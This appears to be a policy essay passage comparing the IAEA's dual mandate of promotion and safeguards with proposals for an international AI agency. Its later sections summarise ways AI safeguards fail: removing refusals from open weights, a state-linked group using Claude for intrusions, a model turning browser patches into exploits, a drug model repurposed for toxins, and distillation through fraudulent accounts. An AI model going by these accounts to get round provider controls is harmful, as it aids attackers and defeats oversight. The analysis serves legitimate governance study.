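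The large recipients in the table abstained or voted against the resolutions, while India, which received little, voted for both. Six countries are too few to show that assistance makes governments less cooperative, and Cuba and Syria were unlikely to vote with Washington in any case. But the table doesn't suggest that assistance won votes either. Argentina and Brazil received about the same amount and voted differently in September.

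Twelve governments abstained in the September vote, and seven of them were still on the Board for the February vote. Five (Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen) then voted to report Iran, while Algeria and South Africa abstained again. The Board had approved the technical cooperation programme for 2005 and 2006 before either vote, so a change in assistance cannot explain why five governments changed their votes within nineteen weeks.

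Diplomacy explains it much better. At the end of January the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China had agreed that the Board would report Iran to the Security Council, which would wait until March before acting. That made voting in favour safer for governments that did not want to oppose Russia and China. Egypt, which had just joined the Board, voted for the resolution after the United States accepted a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Brazil was about to open its own enrichment plant and had reason to care about any precedent that limited enrichment.

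India had the most at stake. In July 2005 President George W. Bush had offered it civilian nuclear trade despite its nuclear weapons, but Congress first had to change American law. Members of Congress warned that a vote for Iran would endanger the offer, and in January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi said publicly that the deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. Although India was also negotiating with Iran over natural gas worth more than $20 billion, it voted with the United States both times. The nuclear agreement took effect in 2008.

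Nuclear benefits therefore did influence at least one vote, but they came from Washington, which could withhold them. Technical cooperation could not influence votes in the same way, because its money is pooled, its projects run for years, and a government keeps its fellowships however it votes. Aid follows a recipient's influence more closely when the donor controls the money. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the Security Council. This pattern suggests that governments think aid can buy votes, though it does not prove that the votes changed.

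The Board's vote in September 2026 follows the pattern of earlier votes. Niger, whose radiotherapy centre the Agency helped to set up, joined Russia and China in voting against reporting Iran. Niger's military rulers have moved closer to Russia since they took power in 2023.

A defender of the programme could fairly answer that assistance was never meant to buy particular votes. It may instead keep developing states from turning against safeguards altogether, and they might react angrily if it stopped. The State Department feared that reaction in 2009, when it opposed withholding money. This argument for assistance is more plausible but much harder to test, because nobody has ever cancelled the whole programme. North Korea left the Agency when the Board suspended most of its help in 1994, but it was also resisting inspectors. Iran stayed in the Agency after losing projects in 2007.

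### The NPT Review Conference of 2026

Parties to the NPT meet every five years to review the treaty, and their disputes show which parts of the bargain they think others have broken. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed document.

Disagreement over Iran was the main reason the 2026 NPT Review Conference did not adopt a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft from thirteen pages to eight in search of agreement, but decided not to put it to the delegates.

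The United States then proposed keeping only the paragraphs on improving the review process. China objected to taking one part out of the package, and Russia also opposed the idea, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Iran joined them in blocking it. The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031.

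Disagreement over peaceful uses did not cause the failure. Delegates from all regions said they supported the treaty's three aims of non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology. A working paper by the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, whose twelve members include Japan, Mexico and Nigeria, described these aims as interdependent and mutually reinforcing.

The Non-Aligned states did complain about access to technology. They asked for a higher target for the Technical Cooperation Fund and for money to carry out projects that the Board had approved but that lacked funding. They also objected to export controls on developing countries and to nuclear-weapon states supplying countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American exception for India supports the last complaint.

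Many of the sharpest complaints by states without nuclear weapons concerned disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said afterwards that it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a successor.

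*A Broken Bargain* (2026), from the British nuclear policy research group BASIC, argues that states accepted inspections in return for both peaceful technology and disarmament, and that neglect of disarmament is now weakening the treaty's authority. The evidence from the New York conference supports this better than the idea that more technical assistance would restore consensus. Members had paid the Technical Cooperation Fund almost its full target for 2025, but a few months later the conference failed over weapons, war and Iran, none of which the fund can affect.

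### Getting members to accept stronger inspections

Joining the NPT did not commit developing states to the Additional Protocol. More than half of the states with a protocol in force are developing countries, but for most of them it adds little work because they have hardly any nuclear activity to report. Countries with more to inspect or a political reason to refuse are harder to persuade. Brazil says it won't accept further restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, and Egypt objects to new obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. Larger assistance projects in medicine or farming would not address either objection.

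The Non-Aligned Movement told the 2026 conference that the older comprehensive agreements are "the universal standard" for verification. Many of its members have additional protocols, so the group was defending a member's right to refuse one. It also expressed full confidence in the Agency's impartiality, so it was not rejecting inspection.

An earlier dispute, from 2012 to 2014, was about how the Agency uses its existing powers. Inspectors used to visit similar plants about equally often, whatever country they were in. The Secretariat increasingly preferred to assess each state as a whole, work out how it could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrate inspections on the most likely routes. Under this "state-level concept", a country where the Agency had found no sign of hidden nuclear work might receive fewer visits to its power reactors.

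At the General Conference in 2012, member states asked the Secretariat to explain the approach to the Board. Russia led the critics, and countries including Argentina, Brazil and Iran shared its fear that inspectors would judge states on political grounds or rely on intelligence from their rivals. The Secretariat's report in 2013 did not satisfy them. In a longer report in 2014, the Secretariat promised that the approach would add no new legal rights or obligations and would rest on objective factors. After two years of argument, the Agency continued with the approach.

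Technical assistance had grown during the previous decade, so it clearly did not buy easy consent. Russia's leading role makes the episode less useful as a test, though, because Russia does not depend on the Agency's projects. The developing states involved also had a reasonable worry about how analysts in Vienna would decide which countries deserve more attention.

The G-77 showed the same caution in a June 2026 speech. It welcomed the Secretariat's assurance that "safeguards by design", which means planning new plants so that inspectors can check them easily, is voluntary and creates no new requirements. It also objected to a "holistic or integrated approach" to safety, security and safeguards, and noted that the Secretariat no longer used the phrase in its safety and security reports. The speech put promotion first among the Agency's functions. India's ambassador delivered it on behalf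 of the group, most of whose members accept inspections that India does not.

Some governments have accepted stronger inspections in exchange for nuclear or economic benefits, but those benefits were far larger than a technical cooperation project and were conditional on the government's actions. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing and accepted the Additional Protocol while arranging to buy its first reactors, and it signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009. Libya accepted the protocol when it gave up its weapons programme to escape sanctions and isolation. India brought a narrow version of the protocol into force in 2014, after receiving an exemption from nuclear trade rules.

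Iran has applied the protocol twice and stopped both times. It began in 2003 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany that offered the prospect of better access to modern technology, and stopped after the Board voted to report it in February 2006. It resumed in January 2016 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, and Iran stopped again in February 2021. Conditional benefits can secure more access for inspectors than unconditional aid, but that access may last only as long as the benefits do.

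## Proposals for an AI agency that shares benefits and restrains danger

Since 2023 researchers, company executives and diplomats have proposed international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) that borrow from the IAEA. Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A company trains such a system, called a model, by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The same model might help both a hospital and someone trying to design a pathogen or break into a computer network. Some researchers also fear that people could lose control of much more capable systems.

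### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of dangerous systems. This was the best-known call for an "IAEA for AI", but it copied only the policing half of the IAEA's mandate, because the agency would not distribute anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the comparison on a world tour in June, according to RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency.

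Critics replied within weeks. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) considers both promotion and policing and assigns them to separate institutions. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced models and supply them to countries that the market serves badly. The paper's examples for the Collaborative include the IAEA's fuel bank and the international authority proposed in 1946. The Collaborative could offer its technology to governments that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI, which would connect it to the standards body's work. But powerful models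 have many uses and are hard to protect from copying, so the Collaborative might spread the capabilities that the other body was trying to contain.

Later that year, in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) asked whether an AI agency could follow the IAEA's example. They cite studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow that link nuclear assistance to weapons programmes, so the main worry about the IAEA's promotional work entered the AI debate early.

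*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed something closer to the 1946 plan. A treaty body would be the only organization allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the results. Governments would not need to persuade private companies to share, but they would first have to take the most valuable part of the industry away from those companies.

### Chips in place of uranium

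Several later proposals treat advanced chips as the IAEA treats enriched uranium, because training a frontier model requires so many of them. The best known is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI. It proposes a group led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits to compensate members for following the rules, and keep advanced chips from states that refused to join. Because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and Dutch and American companies control other essential steps, the group could put those states at a real disadvantage.

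O'Keefe would let recipient states help decide what they receive, because many developing countries feel that the IAEA's assistance fell short of its promises. He also recognizes that a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave the group and keep them. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 after receiving equipment for finding uranium. Model weights would be far more useful than that equipment to a state that left, because they are the whole product.

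Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, copies the dual mandate most closely. His International AI Agency would take over the wording of Article II, with frontier AI in place of atomic energy and unsafe development or use in place of military purposes. His one important change is to make the agency responsible for all frontier AI, whoever made it, so it would start with a remit like the one the IAEA acquired through the NPT. Under a separate agreement, only states that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

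Belfield answers the objection that software is harder to inspect than uranium by pointing to the equipment needed to make it. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He admits that his case weakens if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with far fewer chips.

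Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, care much more about restraint than about sharing benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

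People could keep using existing AI under this agreement. Its limit on training is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so a new member could use that model but not train another on the same scale. Scher and his colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

| Proposal | What participants would receive | What they would accept | Who would check |
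|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative, 2023 | advanced models, education, infrastructure | possibly safety rules or limits on military AI | possibly a separate standards body |
| MAGIC, 2023 | a share of the benefits of jointly developed AI | no advanced development outside the joint body | the members of the treaty |
| Chips for Peace, 2024 | a choice of subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash | domestic safety rules and export controls | international experts, other members, national intelligence agencies |
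| International AI Agency, 2025 | advanced chips, skills, joint projects | common safety standards and monitoring | the agency, at first remotely and later perhaps in data centres |
| Superintelligence agreement, 2025 | security, computing capacity for permitted uses | limits on training and research | the coalition, with the United States and China also checking for themselves |

All but the first of these proposals depend on verifying what developers do. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI. Independent researchers could soon build a public database like the IAEA's collection of news, trade reports and scientific papers. An inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be the nearest equivalent to counting uranium, but a central body would need the power to demand it. Even a perfect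 inventory would not show how dangerous a model was. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on measurable quantities, which have no equivalent for AI capabilities.

### What governments could share

In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by Guterres published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a network to train people and a global fund for countries that lack computing power and expertise. It did not recommend an international AI agency, but said that governments might need one with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious. These priorities were the reverse of OpenAI's, since the UN body would start by sharing benefits and leave inspections for later.

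*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that governments or companies could share with countries: resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and training; the use of finished models, for example at reduced prices; and money, such as part of the profits of AI companies.

Chips and know-how give the recipient the most independence and are the hardest to take back. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off access, but the recipient depends on the company and its government. Money provides no dangerous capability by itself, although a government could spend it on chips. Money would do little for a country that wants a say in how AI develops.

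People who favour sharing AI's benefits disagree about why it should be done. Dennis and her co-authors list economic development, technological independence and the foreign policy goals of the leading AI states as reasons. These can conflict, since a government that wants to spread American influence may welcome the dependence that a recipient wants to avoid.

Proposals also differ on whether benefits should be shared as part of a deal or because everyone is entitled to them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents one argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should therefore share the benefits, but notes that many international agreements are more like deals. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including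 people who contributed nothing to it. They reason partly that where people are born greatly affects their prospects and that inventors build on knowledge accumulated by people all over the world. They contrast Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying, with a London family that kept the obstetric forceps secret for generations.

If they are right, a government that withholds AI until poorer states accept its terms is bargaining with something it owes them. Some conditions would still be acceptable, because being entitled to benefit from AI doesn't entitle a state to use it dangerously. But it would be hard to justify refusing a country a medical application because of how it voted at the UN. Developing states object to country-wide tests for IAEA assistance on similar grounds.

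### Who has something to trade

In 1959 the American, Soviet and British governments could promise the IAEA uranium because they owned it. The chips and models that an AI agency would want belong mostly to companies. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A government that promised other countries cheap access would have to pay the companies or compel them to provide it.

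The American government has not taken the powers it would need to offer inspections either. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and rules out mandatory licensing. Governments can still stop a company from supplying a model. In July Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, wrote that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged its hopes of exporting American AI. A country considering a promise of access would remember the embargo, much as buyers of reactor fuel wanted protection against suppliers who cut them off.

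Open-weight models weaken the bargain further because anyone can download, run and modify them. In their summary of the 2025 report, Clare, Manning and Dennis say people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. Suppose the agency offers the best closed model, which a government values at 10, and the government counts accepting inspections and limits as a loss of 4. With no alternative, it gains 6 by joining. If it can download a model worth 7 to it, joining adds only 3, which is less than the loss of 4, so it does better to stay out.

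Free, downloadable models can weaken an AI agency's offer of access to models, just as plentiful uranium weakened the IAEA's offer. Chips are a stronger inducement because nobody can download them, and a country needs a great many to run even a free model for millions of people. If chips become cheap or China sells enough of its own, that inducement will weaken too.

Benefit sharing has the least influence over the countries that most need restraining. The leading developers are in the United States and China, which don't need an international agency to give them AI. Poorer countries, which would receive most of the help, mostly can't afford to train a frontier model. In return for that help, they could still refuse to host companies that want to avoid the rules and stop chips from being smuggled through their ports. Their membership would also make the rules look less like an arrangement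 between two powers, but none of this would make the United States or China accept limits.

China might also see an American-led agency as a way to keep it behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have secured the American lead, and that rivals will see any AI plan with the same effect as unfair. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join his group, which would rely on export controls that the United States already applies to China.

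### One body or two

The case for having one agency both share AI's benefits and restrain its dangers is that outsiders need a reason to accept limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing resources and technology could bring in states that are not at the forefront of AI. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a 2025 proposal by Robinson calls for a new "Grand Bargain" and for the United States and China to negotiate a UN-convened agency by 2028. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) observes that such proposals generally include distributing the benefits.

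Recent UN consultations support this view of what governments want. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that offered only inspections would therefore not provide what governments, as a group, considered most important. Still, the IAEA's record suggests caution, since assistance attracted members more clearly than it won their support for inspections.

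An agency with both jobs might also learn more. If it provided computing capacity, it could see who asked for unusually large amounts, much as IAEA inspectors can consult records of technical assistance.

One argument for separating benefit sharing from policing is that inspectors need to be trusted. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports the idea of such an agency but says everyone would have to see it as "solely focused on ascertaining the facts". He does not discuss benefit sharing there, but an agency that also distributed models and had to please their recipients would find it harder to meet that standard. Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, written for an American taxpayers' group, objects to any single broad agency because it would struggle with its members' competing priorities. He would have existing UN bodies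 deal with AI in their own fields.

Capture by industry could be a bigger problem for an AI agency than for the IAEA, where there is only weak evidence that promotion made inspectors lenient. The AI agency would probably get its models and chips from the companies it was supposed to inspect. If it accused one of them of hiding a dangerous project, it might lose some of the models or chips it had promised its poorer members.

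Sharing could also encourage a race. Dennis and her co-authors cite modelling work in which a state that is far behind has little reason to compete, because it would probably lose. If others give it technology that narrows the gap, it may decide it could win and take more risks. This is a reason for caution in sharing chips and training methods, but it has little bearing on sharing a crop-disease application.

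Linking policing to sharing benefits could also delay the policing. Uranium inspections could perhaps wait for a bargain over aid like the IAEA's in 2003, but Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An AI agency that had to settle its aid budget before hiring inspectors might therefore start by checking outdated models.

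Several arrangements fall between a single agency with both roles and two unconnected agencies. In one, an independent inspectorate could certify states, and a separate body could supply chips or advanced models only to certified states. The inspectors would have no aid programme to protect, but governments would press them to be lenient because their certificates would be worth a great deal of money.

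A fund is simpler because it could start without waiting for agreement on inspections. According to Belfield, a French government commission recommended a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest before the 2025 Paris summit, along with a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. It also wanted a separate World AI Organization to set binding standards. The fund would depend on donors' goodwill, as the IAEA's assistance does.

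Another option is to attach conditions only to dangerous technology. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting now with digital infrastructure and applications for development, and negotiating the more ambitious schemes later. Governments could provide that help without conditions, and require inspections only in countries that receive large numbers of chips or the weights of the most capable models. This seems the best of the middle options, because a government that refused inspectors would lose access to advanced chips while its farmers and patients kept their applications. It requires separating safe uses from dangerous ones, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a radiotherapy machine.

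### What exists at the end of 2026

No international body yet both shares AI's benefits and restrains its dangers. The UN General Assembly has created the scientific panel and the dialogue that Guterres's advisers recommended. The panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations in their first report because they feared politicising the evidence. The dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session under its current mandate. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that these efforts explicitly exclude military AI, so they do not cover military use, which the second sentence of the IAEA's Article II was written to address.

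Some people want the UN to go further. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single roadmap combining a common way of testing frontier models with fairer access to AI. The United States looks unlikely to support this. It sent working-level officials to Geneva, and Policy Magazine's *Canada’s AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change* says the Trump administration explicitly rejected central international authority over AI.

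China has set up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention no inspections or limits on development, so for now it resembles the IAEA's promotional side more than its policing side.

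Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 1,000 a year, a little over half the number of fellowships and scientific visits the IAEA provided in 2024.

Other funding for capacity building is also modest. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million. IDRC, the Canadian development research agency, describes its own C$110 million programme in *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025). Belfield expects a leading data centre in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, more than a thousand times either amount.

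The strongest existing control is American chip licensing, which one government runs in its own interest. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes that could not buy the chips, and a large group between them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Buyers in the middle group could get more chips by meeting American security requirements, so the rule gave conditional access without an international agency. In May 2025, just before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal it, but kept the power to decide who may buy advanced chips.

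American policy now combines those controls with promotion. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to help other countries get useful AI applications so that fewer would want frontier computing power of their own. The IAEA set up its fuel bank in the similar hope that fewer countries would want to enrich their own uranium. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths.

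Kazakhstan, which hosts the fuel bank, joined Pax Silica at that summit and signed the agreement for China's organisation three weeks later. Governments in its position can seek help from both sides, so each side has a reason not to demand too much in return. American officials reasoned similarly about Atoms for Peace.

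## Can AI's benefits be shared without the dangerous capability?

Some AI proposals would give every country useful applications without conditions and reserve inspections for the dangerous technology. That works only if a provider can share the useful part without the dangerous part. The more fully a provider can do this, the more separable the technology is. Some nuclear goods are completely separable from weapons, and others hardly at all.

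### From a vial of isotopes to an enrichment plant

Technetium-99m, the isotope that hospitals use most for scans, cannot help anyone build a bomb. Half of it decays every six hours, so almost none is left after two days. Sterile flies are equally harmless, as is most of what the IAEA supplies for health, farming and water.

A reactor that makes medical isotopes is more dangerous than the isotopes. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), some research reactors use uranium enriched to 90% to produce isotopes. A country that received such a reactor instead of the isotopes would have weapons-grade fuel.

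A power reactor that runs on imported fuel gives a partial route. Its fresh fuel, at 3 to 5% uranium-235, is no use in a weapon because the mass needed for an explosion would be impractically large. The spent fuel is a harder case. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it would take a very long time to accumulate enough plutonium for a bomb from a power reactor, but its own figures suggest otherwise. It puts plutonium at about 1% of the spent fuel and says that 8 kg is enough for a first bomb. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, estimates that a large reactor needs about 20,000 kg of fuel a year:

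20,000 kg × 1% = 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 times 8 kg

The main obstacle to making weapons from a power reactor's plutonium is extracting it. The spent fuel is intensely radioactive, and separating the plutonium requires a reprocessing plant, which Iran, for example, does not have. The plutonium's mix of isotopes is also poorly suited to weapons. Russia takes back the fuel it supplies to Iran's Bushehr reactor, which leaves Iran almost no way to get plutonium for weapons from it.

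An enrichment plant gives its owner nearly everything. Holdren works through the case of a country that makes 1 kg of uranium at 93% from ordinary reactor fuel at 5%. It needs 19.7 kg of the fuel, and the effort in separative work units (SWU) divides as follows:

Work already done in making the fuel: 19.7 kg × 7.29 SWU per kg = 143.6 SWU

Work still to do: 58.0 SWU

Share already done: 143.6 ÷ 201.6 = 71%

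Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Enriching it to 60%, the level of the Iranian stockpile that inspectors can no longer verify, takes about 97%. Estimates vary by a few points because plants leave different amounts of uranium-235 in their waste.

A civilian enrichment plant is also far larger than a bomb requires. Supplying one large power reactor takes about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, or the output of some 2,900 modern centrifuges. A simple bomb takes about 10,000 SWU and a more efficient design about half that, so the same centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year. The owner would still have to build the weapon, which Holdren says could take between a month and a year.

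### AI goods on the same scale

Governments and companies can share AI in forms that differ in risk as much as the vial and the centrifuge do. The table lists six, roughly from safest to most dangerous.

| What a country receives | What it can do | What the provider can still monitor or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| A finished product, such as a drug or crop advice | use the product | future supplies |
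| A narrow model, such as one that recognises a plant disease | perform one task, often offline | future updates |
| Hosted access to a general model | ask for anything the provider's filters allow | every request; the provider can limit or close the account |
| Rented computing power | train or run models of its choice | the amount of computing and some signs of its purpose; the provider can end the rental |
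| Open weights | run, copy and modify the model, and remove its safeguards | nothing |
| Training know-how | build its own models, if it has chips and data | further teaching |

A drug discovered with AI can be shared without sharing the AI. Narrow models can also be shared without the dangerous capability. For example, nobody can turn a model that diagnoses cassava disease into a hacking tool. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who get a diagnosis from such a model by photographing a leaf. They don't need a phone signal because the model is small enough to run on the handset.

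A narrow model can still be dangerous if its subject is, however. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company took a model they used to avoid poisonous molecules and set it to search for them instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them, which would have been much harder than listing them. Such models need screening by subject, as the IAEA's projects do.

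With hosted access, a company keeps a general model's weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can record the requests and refuse some of them, but misuse still occurs. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic detected the campaign through monitoring after it had begun, then closed the accounts.

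A provider that rents out computing power knows less about how it is used, since a customer may be training anything. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The companies would also need to know who the customer is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of China's Alibaba.

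Open weights leave the provider with no control over misuse, and there is direct evidence that they could help attackers. Software developers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. In an October 2026 test listed in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an open-weight Chinese model turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's researchers ran the test themselves, so it shows that criminals could do this cheaply, but not how many have.

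Know-how is the hardest benefit to take back, because engineers can't unlearn it. But it is of little use alone. Dennis and her co-authors note that a developer who learns how a company trained its model still needs the chips and the data. There is little direct evidence on the misuse of shared AI training methods. The nearest comparison is India, whose scientists kept what they had learned abroad after foreign governments cut off nuclear cooperation.

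### One file for the tutor and the attacker

The six forms are harder to separate from dangerous capability than nuclear goods are, because a general model has both useful and dangerous abilities. A radiotherapy machine cannot enrich uranium, but the weights that help a child with algebra can also help someone break into a bank's network. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability remains, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little extra training.

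Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered texts related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model did about as well on other subjects as an unfiltered one, and it resisted considerable efforts to teach it the missing material afterwards. But it was small, and it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method suits biology much better than hacking, because dangerous biological knowledge is fairly specialised, while finding flaws in programs is an ordinary part of programming.

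The problem is worse because model weights can be copied. One recent Chinese model's weights consist of 750 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 750 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. If someone steals 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, an inspector who weighs what remains will find the gap, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. The IAEA's basic method of comparing records with the material in storage therefore has no counterpart for weights.

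### How long withholding a model works

If a company shares only hosted access, it keeps some control over its best model's abilities until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good one. Several groups have measured how long that takes.

| Source | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
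| Mozilla, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days for the best open-weight model |
| Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months on cyber capabilities |

Epoch AI and its 2026 update use an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as the leader, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cyber figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is the most relevant to misuse.

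The true delay may be longer than the general averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the fairer measure. Even so, withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities by less than a year. A government that refuses to sell an enrichment plant can delay a customer for much longer, because a plant takes years to build.

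Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, shortens the delay. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although it doesn't sell access in China. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

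Anthropic favours export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. But it can count accounts and requests directly, and it has stronger evidence of how the companies evaded its limits than of how much they gained. It caught one of the three, MiniMax, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

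Providers have trouble spotting distillation because each question looks harmless on its own. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that act on a model's answers and found them generally insufficient. It also estimates that a few thousand questions, costing tens of dollars, can be enough to copy useful abilities. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across thousands of accounts, such as many variations on one narrow request, but this method is better at catching large campaigns than slow ones.

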